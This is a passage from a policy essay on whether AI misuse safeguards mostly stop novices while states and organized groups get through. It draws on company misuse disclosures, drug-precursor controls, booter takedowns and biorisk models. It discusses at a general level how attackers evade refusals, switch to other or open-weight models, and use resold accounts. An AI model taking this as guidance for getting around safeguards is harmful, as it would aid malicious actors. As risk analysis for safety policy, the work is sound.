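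The most careful attackers are also missing from the disclosures. Many of those who do appear gave themselves away. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and hid their location, but then told Claude their institutions and job titles. While asking Gemini to help with a script, TEMP.Zagros revealed the address of the server that controlled its malware and the encryption key. A state service that trained its staff to avoid such mistakes would be harder to find, so disclosures probably understate how often the most capable states get through.

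Companies also learn little about misuse of models they do not run. OpenAI learned that Chinese law enforcement was running DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers only because a user mentioned it to ChatGPT. If that user had given up on ChatGPT after the first refusal, OpenAI would have recorded an abandoned attempt, even though the campaign had continued elsewhere.

The companies' rules also affect who appears in the disclosures. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so a government employee there breaks its rules just by logging in. It banned the two toxin researchers for this reason. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule. Anthropic also searched specifically for activity by adversarial state institutions, so it predictably found state-linked researchers. Without a comparable search for novices, it is impossible to tell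 from the number of cases which group is more common.

These omissions distort the picture in different directions. Leaving out people who gave up makes friction look less effective than it is, while leaving out people who switched to another model makes it look more effective. Well-resourced attackers look rarer than they are when careful states go undetected, but more common when disclosures favor notable cases. More case studies of the same kind would not correct for all of these biases.

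### Figures that companies could publish

Companies could keep publishing notable cases but add a few totals for everyone who made clearly harmful requests:

| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Number of users who tried, by class of attacker and type of harm | How many people friction had a chance to stop |
| Share who stopped after a refusal, a delay or a ban | Which kinds of friction end attempts |
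| Share who returned on another account or another company's model | How many had only moved |
| Harmful answers each user received before a ban | Whether the company acted in time |
| A random sample of banned accounts | How unusual the notable cases are |

The most useful figure would be the number of abandoned attempts in each class. If 95% of novices and 10% of well-resourced groups stopped after the same safeguard, friction would be shifting misuse strongly toward the well-resourced groups. If the figures were 60% and 50%, the shift would be slight. Companies could publish such totals without revealing their detection methods, although they might have to combine small groups so that a state could not recognize its own operation.

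Sorting users into classes would be difficult because the model may have supplied the skill behind a sophisticated attack. Companies would do better to look at what users knew before they got help, how they paid and whether they worked as a team. OpenAI found useful signs of teamwork in a cluster of Korean-language accounts. Many were active in the same short periods while each worked on a different technical task, which suggests an organization with several staff or a strict division of labour. Where the evidence is unclear, a company could report users as "unknown" instead of guessing.

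Companies already exchange some information about attackers. OpenAI, for example, found that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed was run by a group OpenAI had banned the year before. If companies compared all serious bans this way, they could estimate how often banned users turn up at a competitor. They would still miss anyone who had switched to an open-weight model on their own computer.

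Companies could also estimate how many attackers they miss by comparing their own findings with tips from outsiders. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 100 malicious networks in a year, and outside investigators report 20, ten of which the company had already found. If those 20 are typical, monitoring catches about half of all networks, so there are about 200. Anthropic has some of the data for this, since it learned of the operation in the Central African Republic from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The true total would probably be higher than the estimate, because careless attackers are easier for both the company and outsiders to find.

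## What happened when other dangerous goods were made harder to get

AI companies' case studies leave out the people who gave up, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether friction stops novices more often than states. The evidence is better for some older controls, because researchers could count drug laboratories, hospital patients or cyberattacks before and after a change. The closest precedent is the US effort to keep the ingredients of methamphetamine away from its makers. Like the safeguards on AI models, it came to include identity checks, usage limits and records of what each customer did. It also targeted a similar mix of people, from those cooking small batches to large trafficking organizations.

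### The supply shock of 1995

Most methamphetamine recipes require ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. These chemicals are precursors, meaning they become part of the finished drug. Drug makers can replace the other ingredients, but producing these two takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so a control near the source can affect many drug makers at once.

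In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied what happened after US authorities shut down a company in mid-1995 that was diverting methamphetamine precursors to illegal producers. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions nearly returned to their old levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. They attributed the disruption to a highly concentrated supply of precursors and warned that it might be hard to repeat for other drugs.

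These figures cover the whole market, so they are not evidence of a shift in share between small and large producers. But they show that cutting off a shared source can reduce harm substantially until producers find another. The nearest equivalent in AI is withholding a leading model from everyone.

Some controls seem to have lasted much longer. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 laws and police actions. In 2006, the United States regulated sodium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine. The proportion of people reporting cocaine use in the past year then fell by 32%, with little or no recovery over the following years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine producers have fewer substitutes and cannot move as easily as methamphetamine producers. They call for other researchers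 to confirm such remarkable results.

### Limits at the pharmacy counter

Methamphetamine producers responded to each new federal law by switching to sources it did not cover. A 1988 law regulated precursors in bulk powder but not in tablets. Later laws restricted tablets but exempted blister packs, so many small laboratories began using ordinary cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted those medicines too. Most states limited customers to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month and required identification, and many made shops keep a logbook of buyers.

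Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the different dates of these laws to separate their effects from national trends. They estimated how many fewer laboratories the police discovered because of the laws:

| Amount a laboratory could make at a time | Change in laboratories discovered |
|---|---|
| Under 2 ounces | −32% |
| 2 to 8 ounces | −54% |
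| 9 ounces or more | −22%, not statistically significant |
| All laboratories | −36% |

The middle group lost more than the smallest producers, and the largest laboratories lost least. Total production capacity within a state fell by only about 26%. The true fall could be somewhat larger, because the logbooks may have helped the police find the remaining laboratories.

Dobkin and colleagues found that after the state laws took effect, methamphetamine's price did not rise, its purity did not fall, and the proportions of workers and hospital patients who tested positive for it did not change significantly. Supply from outside the state, especially from Mexico, probably filled the gap. They cite an estimate that large laboratories, found mainly in Mexico, supplied 65% of methamphetamine just before the laws and 80% afterwards.

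The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that domestic laboratories making less than ten pounds at a time supplied 35% of the methamphetamine used in the country in 2004. By a rough calculation, if their output fell by 26% and total consumption stayed the same, larger producers had to make up about 9% of consumption, which would have raised their own output by about 14%.

The evidence from the pharmacy limits therefore supports a shift in all three senses. Production moved to other suppliers, large organizations gained a bigger share of it, and they probably also produced more than before. A 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, which Giommoni and colleagues summarize, measured the change in imports directly. The restrictions more than doubled the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States. In the areas farthest from the Mexican border, the import share rose from about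 40% to between 60% and 75%. Imports offset 62% to 83% of the price rise that would otherwise have followed.

Stricter limits had similar results. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found fewer small laboratories after Mississippi required a prescription for these medicines, but no effect on the price of methamphetamine. They thought production might move out of state. In the Czech Republic, tighter retail rules reduced neither arrests nor hospital admissions for non-fatal poisoning. Giommoni and colleagues report that the researchers there attributed this to a shift to more organized groups, which bought their precursors in neighbouring countries. The researchers did not measure this shift.

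In the longer run, large producers came to dominate the US market. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA figures showing that US production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015, while Mexico became the major supplier. The price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015. Felbab-Brown (2026) told the US Senate that Mexican groups had set up laboratories in Europe and Africa over the previous five years and were teaching local criminals their methods, so large organizations can pass their skills on to smaller ones. But many things changed over these decades, and the whole expansion can't be blamed on limits at US pharmacies.

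The limits still had some value because small laboratories produce toxic waste. They also inconvenienced people with colds, though Dobkin and colleagues did not estimate by how much. The limits' main weakness was that large producers did not buy their ingredients at pharmacies. In Giommoni and colleagues' review, five of the ten wholesale controls had some effect, compared with seven of the 25 retail controls. Both closures of companies that diverted precursors worked.

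Most friction on AI models resembles a pharmacy's purchase limit, because it applies to individual customers. An intelligence service that runs its own model avoids this friction, but one that needs the leading commercial model has to get past the same safeguards as a novice.

### Closing shops that sell cyberattacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Their customers need little skill, and the police believe many are minors. Some want to knock an opponent out of an online game. As with resellers of AI access, a few people do the technical work for many customers.

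Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured the effect of police action by comparing the number of attacks each week with the number expected from the season and the long-term trend. Their data came from decoy computers that recorded attacks and from totals that the booters published. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used similar methods to study later closures.

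| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closed its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police closed the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seized 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seized 49 addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seized 13 addresses, May 2023 | No clear fall | None |

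Before the 2018 seizures, there were three major booters and many small ones. The FBI closed two of the three, and the survivor ended up with about 60% of the market as the market recovered. Sales became more concentrated, but attacks did not shift toward well-resourced attackers, because the customers who ordered them were still mostly unskilled. The concentration also gave the police an obvious next target, and Collier and colleagues expected that closing the survivor would be especially disruptive.

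The same thing did not happen after December 2022. The two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived but did not take over the customers of those that closed. New, smaller booters filled the gap instead. Removing some sellers therefore does not always strengthen the largest ones that remain.

Of the 48 booters that police closed in December 2022, 23 never returned. The other 25 did, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 the police closed 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned. Vu and colleagues suggest that closures may drive out only the less committed operators. If so, the first round of friction can look much more effective than the next, because the people most likely to quit leave in the first round.

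Some customers moved too. About a quarter of the visitors to closed sites tried more than one of them, so at least that many knew of alternatives. Sites that reopened under new addresses had 80% to 90% fewer visits than before, but total attacks still recovered, perhaps because customers found new booters or other methods. The booter closures are good evidence of displacement and, in one case, of a shift in market share among sellers, but they are not evidence that friction increases misuse by states or other well-resourced attackers.

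Measures aimed at customers sometimes worked better than their cost would suggest. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on US targets kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the adverts deterred people from becoming customers. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds, but note that the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

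Payment obstacles also deterred customers. After PayPal shut down accounts linked to booters, only 11% of one large booter's PayPal customers switched to paying in Bitcoin. Some of the rest may have gone to a competitor, and the booter probably remained profitable. Both cases fit the claim that mild friction stops many casual offenders. But a teenager who wants to win a game is probably much easier to discourage than someone planning a mass killing.

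### How often crime moves elsewhere

Researchers have tested for displacement more broadly in ordinary crime. Situational crime prevention makes a particular crime harder or riskier, for example with better locks, without trying to change the offender. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, with 574 observations that could show whether crime had moved, for instance to another place or type of target.

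Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefit", in which crime also fell where the measure did not apply. This can happen when offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of measures in larger areas and also found that displacement was not common.

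The 26% figure means that about a quarter of the observations showed signs of some displacement, not that 26% of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that reviewers looked for evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and advises using the figures as a general guide. Studies can also miss displacement they were not designed to find, such as a burglar taking up online fraud.

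These findings suggest that not every blocked attacker goes elsewhere. They do not show whether safeguards shift the share of misuse toward well-resourced actors, because the figures do not separate poor offenders from well-resourced ones. They may also understate displacement between AI models, since a burglar has to find and study a new target, while a blocked user can send the same request to another company's model within seconds. Refusals by one model could also reduce misuse of others, if people assume that those models would refuse too.

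### When a novice's exit creates an opening

Large traffickers gained from the pharmacy limits because customers of the small laboratories that closed still wanted methamphetamine and were willing to pay someone else for it. A would-be mass killer who gives up leaves no paying customers for others to serve, and a government does not become more interested in starting an epidemic because a stranger has abandoned the idea. For this kind of misuse, the drug market is therefore a poor reason to expect the number of attacks by states to rise. Their share of attacks could still rise because there were fewer novices.

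Aircraft hijackings are a closer comparison in this respect, since hijackers do not serve paying customers. Collier and colleagues describe a study of measures against hijacking between 1931 and 2003. It found that metal detectors and increased enforcement significantly reduced hijackings, but tighter screening of baggage and customers did not. A metal detector can expose an armed hijacker at the first attempt, whereas someone whose prompt fails can usually try another.

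Such a study would be much harder to run on AI-assisted mass killing. Before the pharmacy limits, police found an average of about 14 methamphetamine laboratories per state each month, which gave researchers enough cases to detect a fall of 36%. Attempts at mass killing with a pathogen are so rare that a similar fall could go unnoticed for decades.

Criminal access to AI is closer to the drug case. Fraudsters and extortionists expect to make money, so they have a reason to keep paying for stolen keys and resold accounts. When an AI company shuts down one reseller, others can compete for its customers, as new booters did after the police seizures. If friction made it too hard for inexperienced criminals to run their own attacks, some might hire a gang that could. The gang would then carry out more attacks than before, not just a larger share of them.

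Purchase limits hamper drug makers repeatedly because they use up their precursor chemicals and have to obtain more for every batch. Friction is weaker for AI in this respect, because a downloaded model does not run out and one person can copy it for another at almost no cost.

The substitutes for drugs and AI also differ in who can use them. Large traffickers could replace US pharmacies with foreign suppliers and smuggling routes, which a person cooking at home could not easily do. Novices and states can both switch to an open-weight model if one is good enough, so displacement does not necessarily favour well-resourced actors. The drug precedent is more relevant when the substitute requires a lot of money or staff, as when a company secretly copies a leading model through thousands of accounts.

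## Which attackers account for catastrophic risk

Friction that stops novices is worth having if they account for most catastrophic risk, even if every state gets past it. If a few states and large groups account for most of the risk, stopping novices changes little, and a small slowdown for defenders could outweigh the gain. Which attackers account for most of the risk depends on how many there are in each class, how many of them want mass harm, how often they would succeed and how much damage a success would do. The answer differs between biology, cyberattack and repression.

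### The risk-chain model

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model to compare many weak actors with a few powerful ones. It treats a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which an actor must complete to succeed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarizes the steps: the actor forms a malicious or reckless intention, arrives at a biological idea, turns the idea into data such as a pathogen's genome, turns the data into a living organism, grows and tests the organism, and releases it.

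In the model, an actor's power combines skill, money and other resources. The first assumption is that power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The second is that the chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, so very weak actors nearly always fail and very strong ones nearly always succeed. If an actor has a chance *s* of completing each of *N* equally hard steps, the chance of completing all of them is *s*^*N*. The expected number of successes in a class of *n* such actors is *n* × *s*^*N*.

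Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of actors falls tenfold each time power rises tenfold, and that an actor with power *x* completes a step with probability x/(x + 10). In the last column, one of the six steps is much harder, and the actor completes it with probability x/(x + 1,000).

| Class (number, power) | One step | Three steps | Six steps | Six steps, one much harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
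| Novices (10,000, power 1) | 909 | 7.5 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |
| Skilled individuals (1,000, power 10) | 500 | 125 | 16 | 0.3 |
| Organized groups (100, power 100) | 91 | 75 | 56 | 5.6 |
| States (10, power 1,000) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Share from groups and states | 7% | 39% | 81% | 97% |

In this example, a novice has a 9% chance of succeeding at each step and about a one in 1.8 million chance of completing all six. A state has a 99% chance at each step and about a 94% chance of completing all six. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same general conclusion that if an attack happens, a powerful actor probably carried it out, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source of an attack. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most.

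Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, reports their conclusion in reverse, saying that weak actors together account for most of the danger. Their abstract makes that claim only about short chains. The difference matters here because AI may shorten the chain.

Suppose an AI model reliably did three of the six steps for anyone who asked. Successes in the example would rise from 81 to 217. Novices and skilled individuals would account for 86% of the increase, even though groups and states had caused 81% of the original successes. AI therefore need not add the most risk through the attackers who already cause most of it, which is the best argument for friction that stops only the weaker classes. But skilled individuals make up nearly all of that 86%, and a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to evade may not stop them.

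The example also treats every actor as equally willing and every success as equally harmful. Neither is likely.

### Motive and deterrence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for worrying about weak actors in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make nuclear explosives from everyday materials. Millions of people could then destroy a city, and a few of them would, whatever the punishment. The argument holds even if such people are rare, provided that the weapon is cheap, defences are weak and the police cannot watch everybody. Bostrom also describes a danger from powerful actors, in which a new technology gives states a strong reason to strike first.

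States fear retaliation, as supporters of friction point out, and a contagious disease could also spread back to their own population. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* therefore assigns most of the risk of a biological catastrophe to terrorists, because many people and groups would want to cause one if they had the means. It compares the chance of a state deliberately releasing such a biological weapon to that of deliberate nuclear use, and warns that the whole breakdown is based on rough judgement.

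Deterrence does not prevent accidents, however. The same author attributes more than 80% of the risk from state weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorized release. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the 1977 influenza pandemic may also have begun with an accidental release. A state programme that used AI to make more dangerous organisms could therefore raise the risk even if the state never intended to use them.

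Fear of retaliation can also push states toward deadlier weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* found no evidence that a state had tried to build a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's survival. But it argues that mutual deterrence could give states a reason to build one if politics became less stable or the treaty banning biological weapons broke down. War weakens restraint too. Japan used plague to start an epidemic in China during the Second World War.

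Criminal gangs have money and staff, but causing mass death would earn them nothing and would draw an intense police response. Cults and terrorist organizations may lack these restraints. Montague thinks the most worrying actor is a group large enough to pay for a serious programme, small enough to avoid notice and malevolent enough to want mass death. Such a group counts as well-resourced, so friction that stops only novices would not stop it.

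### How many lone attackers biology might add

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk from lone attackers, defined as one to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organization. The model multiplies the number of people with enough money by the share who could make a known virus, the share who could overcome practical obstacles such as detection, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that a release starts an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths and by the number of deaths such an epidemic would cause.

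Righetti compares the present with a scenario in which AI is a good laboratory coach and planner and has no safeguards. In that scenario, another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering could make a virus as complex as influenza. Where the table shows two values, the second is for this scenario. The last row is the product of the rounded values above it.

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
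|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of successful releases | 70% → 18% | 23% → 63% | 8% → 19% |

The rounded values imply one successful release about every 115 years without the AI coach and one about every 15 years with it. Righetti gives a release a 20% chance of starting an epidemic. After simulating the uncertainty in each value, Righetti estimates that the coach would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five highly accurate forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was a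 rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

In this model, AI also shifts the danger from PhDs to people with much less training. Trained biologists cause most of the small existing risk, and a classifier that makes them work harder does little to stop them from using what they already know. Most of the added risk comes from people who need AI guidance and would have to keep asking for it. If the numbers are roughly right, a safeguard that stopped these people would prevent most of the added deaths, even if every trained biologist evaded it.

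Righetti studied lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to help them. The estimate excludes states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax, so it shows that lone attackers could add a lot of risk, but not that they would add more than all other attackers.

Righetti also uses past plots, surveys and looser comparisons such as gym membership to estimate how long attackers would persist. Of the people who put a month into such a project, he estimates that 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. By these estimates, safeguards that added a month to a three-month project would stop about a quarter of those who would otherwise have finished, but adding a month to a year-long project would stop only about 8%. Friction would therefore work best against attackers who need the least time,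 unless they can get all the help they need in one sitting.

### Are motivated and competent people the missing ingredient?

Biological terrorism has been rare. *Going Viral* uses a database that listed 107 incidents as of its last update in 2017. Perhaps few people want to commit mass murder, or perhaps many do but lack the ability. It is hard to tell which from the record alone, because people who cannot make a virus tend to choose guns or explosives instead.

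How much friction matters depends on this difference. If would-be attackers lack only ability, AI could supply it, and safeguards matter a great deal. If hardly anyone who wants mass death has the discipline to run a long project, AI coaching would add few attackers, and safeguards would have few to stop.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that as more people gain access to biotechnology, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to destroy humanity. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, objects that Ord does not show that wider access would soon give such people the means to do so. Thorstad also denies that the cult Aum Shinrikyo, Ord's main example of the motive, sought to destroy humanity. Jefferson and colleagues, among the experts Thorstad cites, expected any biological attack to use an imperfect strain and crude methods, and to cause far fewer casualties than in the usual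 scenarios. Their *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the threat from home laboratories as one of the field's "myths".

That scepticism about ability predates current AI models, which have helped novices with hard laboratory tasks in studies by the UK AI Security Institute. These studies cannot resolve the doubt about motive.

Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training that gives people dangerous skills also gives them a moral code. AI gives people the ability without the skill, so someone can do harm without joining a profession that might restrain them. If so, the good behaviour of today's virologists is weak evidence of how people would behave if they got the same ability from a chatbot.

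Exceptions include Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory who, the FBI concluded, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Training also screens people, because those who cannot work patiently for years tend to drop out. An impulsive person with an AI coach might still be too impulsive to finish an attack.

Righetti assumes the opposite of what Schneier's argument implies, with PhDs in laboratory biology ten times as likely as science graduates to try in a given year. That may be reasonable while graduates know they would probably fail. But if everyone who became able to make the virus tried as often as the PhDs, the rounded values would give an 8.6% annual chance of an epidemic with the AI coach, instead of 1.4%. If every class were a tenth as willing as Righetti assumes, the chance would be about 0.14%, no higher than the estimate for today.

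The behaviour of people who can already make such a virus can narrow this range a little. Righetti's values imply that about 30,000 PhDs could do so. At 0.3 attempts per million people each year, the expected number of attempts over 30 years would be 0.27, and the chance of none would be 76%. At ten times that rate, the chance of none would be 7%. Three decades without an attempt would therefore be evidence against a very high rate among trained people, but it could not distinguish a low rate from a negligible one, and it would provide almost no evidence about people without training.

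### What large programmes achieved

Aum Shinrikyo had several thousand members, some with advanced skills in chemistry and biology. Righetti cites estimates that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. It repeatedly failed to make biological weapons, including anthrax, and turned to chemical ones. According to Ord, its attacks with sarin and VX killed 22 people and injured thousands. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 in today's money on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000.

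Aum's failure supports both sides. If a rich group with trained members could not make a working biological weapon in the early 1990s, an untrained person would probably have done worse. But the group already had the money, the buildings and the will to kill, so it might have lacked little besides good advice. An AI model could add more danger by advising one such group than by advising a thousand people who have none of those things. A similar group today could also pay for help bypassing the model's safeguards.

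The Soviet programme was far larger. Righetti cites estimates that it cost $35 billion, compared with $700 million for the American one. Ord writes that it employed 9,000 scientists at its height and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons each of smallpox and plague. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* adds that it developed agents that were more virulent, resisted treatment or were harder to diagnose. The programme is also the main counterexample to the claim that states avoid contagious weapons.

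Thorstad replies by citing a bioweapons expert's view that, as far as outsiders know, two decades of Soviet work never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. This is somewhat reassuring about small programmes, since even huge resources did not guarantee success. It is less reassuring about accidents, because a weapon too unpredictable to be useful in war can still be catastrophic if it escapes.

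Montague argues that such weapons are hard to make because a pathogen's spread depends mostly on the people and surroundings it encounters, so nobody can calculate it from the design. A developer of a new pathogen has to test how it spreads, change it and test again. Montague considers this tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and thinks AI cannot remove the problem because the necessary data do not exist. Lone attackers could not afford the tests, and most states would not want the weapon.

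This is the case in the last column of the risk-chain example, where groups and states cause 97% of successes. If Montague is right, limiting access to design advice adds little security, and governments should look for the traces that large testing programmes leave. But the argument covers only new pathogens with global effects, a narrower scope than the conclusion suggests. Montague considers known pathogens less dangerous because doctors already understand them. Righetti's model covers known viruses and counts anything that kills more than 10,000 people as an epidemic. Novices can therefore account for most of the risk of a serious epidemic while large programmes account for most of the risk of one that threatens civilization.

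### Why one answer helps attackers unequally

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains how the same information can be dangerous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a terrorist does. Someone with a perfect nuclear design still needs a state's resources to build the weapon, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Attackers also differ in what they could have discovered unaided. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, because they probably know it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery on their own.

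Lewis and colleagues consider the hardest missing piece of knowledge the most hazardous, because supplying it brings an attacker closest to success. For a novice, that piece may be practical know-how that any virologist has, while for a state team it may be an idea that nobody has had. A classifier that blocks standard laboratory advice withholds a lot from the novice and almost nothing from the state team, and one that blocks only the most advanced research does the reverse.

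Information is also especially dangerous when it can replace a resource the attacker lacks. Advice that replaces a trained colleague helps a novice working alone more than it helps an institute with a hundred trained staff. But if the institute lacks only one rare specialist, advice that replaces the specialist could help it more than any advice would help the novice.

Secrecy can also hamper defence. In 2013, researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed existing antitoxins did not work against it. This limited who could develop a treatment. Other laboratories later obtained the bacterium and found that existing antitoxins did work. Lewis and colleagues recommend releasing information in whatever way most disadvantages attackers relative to defenders. Vetted access to AI has the same aim.

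### The verdict for biology

For known contagious pathogens, stopping novices probably lowers the risk of catastrophe even if every state gets past the safeguards. Once a disease spreads by itself, its death toll depends little on the budget of whoever released it. In the two-class cost example, if a novice's successful attack did as much harm as a group's, the safeguards would cut expected harm by about 85% instead of 24%.

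The damage from a weapon that does not spread from person to person, such as anthrax or a toxin, depends on how much an attacker can produce and deliver. Resources therefore matter much more for these weapons than for contagious ones, and friction that stops only novices prevents a smaller share of the harm.

The verdict on contagious pathogens could reverse with a different estimate of how often groups like Aum arise. In Righetti's rounded values, unguarded AI adds about 0.06 successful releases by lone attackers each year. Suppose, as a guess, that it would also raise an Aum-like group's chance of a successful release from 5% to 50%. AI would then add as many releases by groups as by lone attackers if a new group arose every seven or eight years. If one arose every 50 years, AI would add almost seven times as many releases by lone attackers as by groups.

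Safeguards might also cause harm indirectly. Righetti's figures imply about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year from lone attackers, which is the most that safeguards against them could prevent. That benefit would disappear if safeguards added a one-in-2,000 chance each year of a state programme causing an epidemic that killed 25 million people. They could add such a risk by slowing work on vaccines, or by persuading a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, if the model then helped the programme. One in 2,000 is small enough that experts could easily disagree about whether a given release adds more risk than that.

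If the willingness to try were ten times lower than Righetti assumes, the saving would fall to about 1,200 deaths, and an extra chance of one in 20,000 would cancel it. Evidence that Montague's testing problem also applies to known viruses would further weaken the case for stopping novices, while evidence that untrained people are as willing as Schneier's argument implies would strengthen it.

### The verdict for cyberattack

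States have more often been willing to cause damage with cyberattacks, and some have probably caused far more than they intended. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware spread by itself between networks and wiped computers, disabling the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck and even reaching Russian companies. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Fear of blowback did not prevent the attack, perhaps because the hackers did not expect the malware to spread so far.

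NotPetya also shows that other attackers can acquire a state's abilities. It used a technique that the US National Security Agency developed and an unknown group leaked. North Korean hackers had used the same technique a month earlier in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. Friction on AI models would not have stopped any of these states from using a technique that was already public.

Individuals can release self-spreading malware without a state's backing. In 2000, a student in the Philippines released the ILOVEYOU worm, which infected millions of computers within days. The damage depended more on how easily the worm spread than on its author's budget. Software makers have since fixed many of the weaknesses that made this easy, so a similar attack now takes more steps, which favours stronger attackers.

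AI may remove those steps again. Schneier compares its users to "script kiddies", people who use hacking tools they could not have written. Current models can carry out attacks with little direction, though they do better with a skilled user. In the risk-chain example, cutting the number of steps from six to three raises novices' and skilled individuals' combined share of successes from 19% to 61%.

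Even if weaker attackers account for a larger share of successes, groups and states could still cause most of the harm. If each success by a group or state did 50 times as much damage as one by a weaker attacker, groups and states would cause 78% of the harm even when only one step remained. A state can spend years preparing access to a power grid and then use it during a war, and a novice with a good model cannot easily do the same. Attacks by novices using the same model may also resemble one another, so a single software fix could stop thousands of them.

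Friction that stops only novices is therefore more useful against common cybercrime than against the worst cyberattacks. A shift toward well-resourced actors would be harmful on balance if the same friction slowed the repair of software that states attack. This conclusion would move closer to the one for contagious pathogens if unskilled people with AI began to cause damage on NotPetya's scale. It would also change if friction for vetted defenders fell close to zero.

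### The verdict for repression

Novices hardly matter for repression, because silencing a population requires police, prisons or control of the telephone network, and AI advice does not supply them. Governments killed tens of millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century, far more people than terrorists ever have.

The restraints that apply to biological weapons are also weak for domestic surveillance. A government that watches its own citizens risks little retaliation from abroad, and it can choose its targets, whereas a disease can spread back to its own troops. The motive is also more common, since far more rulers want to stay in power than want a pandemic.

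The need for willing staff has been a more important limit. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 150,000 informants for a population of about 16 million. Each of them cost money and could refuse an order, warn a victim or change sides. AI that reads messages, recognizes faces and writes reports can replace many such people. Lewis and colleagues' point about substitution therefore applies to labour as well as knowledge. Replacing labour with AI favours the state, which already has the data and the power to arrest.

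Friction that stops only novices would prevent almost none of this harm. It would also barely change well-resourced actors' share of misuse, because they already account for nearly all of it. Safeguards help only if they deny something to governments themselves, but the surveillance platform in Mali continued on local models after Anthropic banned its designer. Safeguards are most likely to hinder poorer governments that still need a leading model to finish designing such a system.

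Exemptions from friction could matter more than the friction itself, because vetting can confirm a government agency's identity but not how it will treat its own citizens. The conclusion about novices would change only if AI let a handful of people seize or hold power without the officials and soldiers that rulers have always needed. A small group could then become as dangerous as a state, and stopping it early would be much more valuable.
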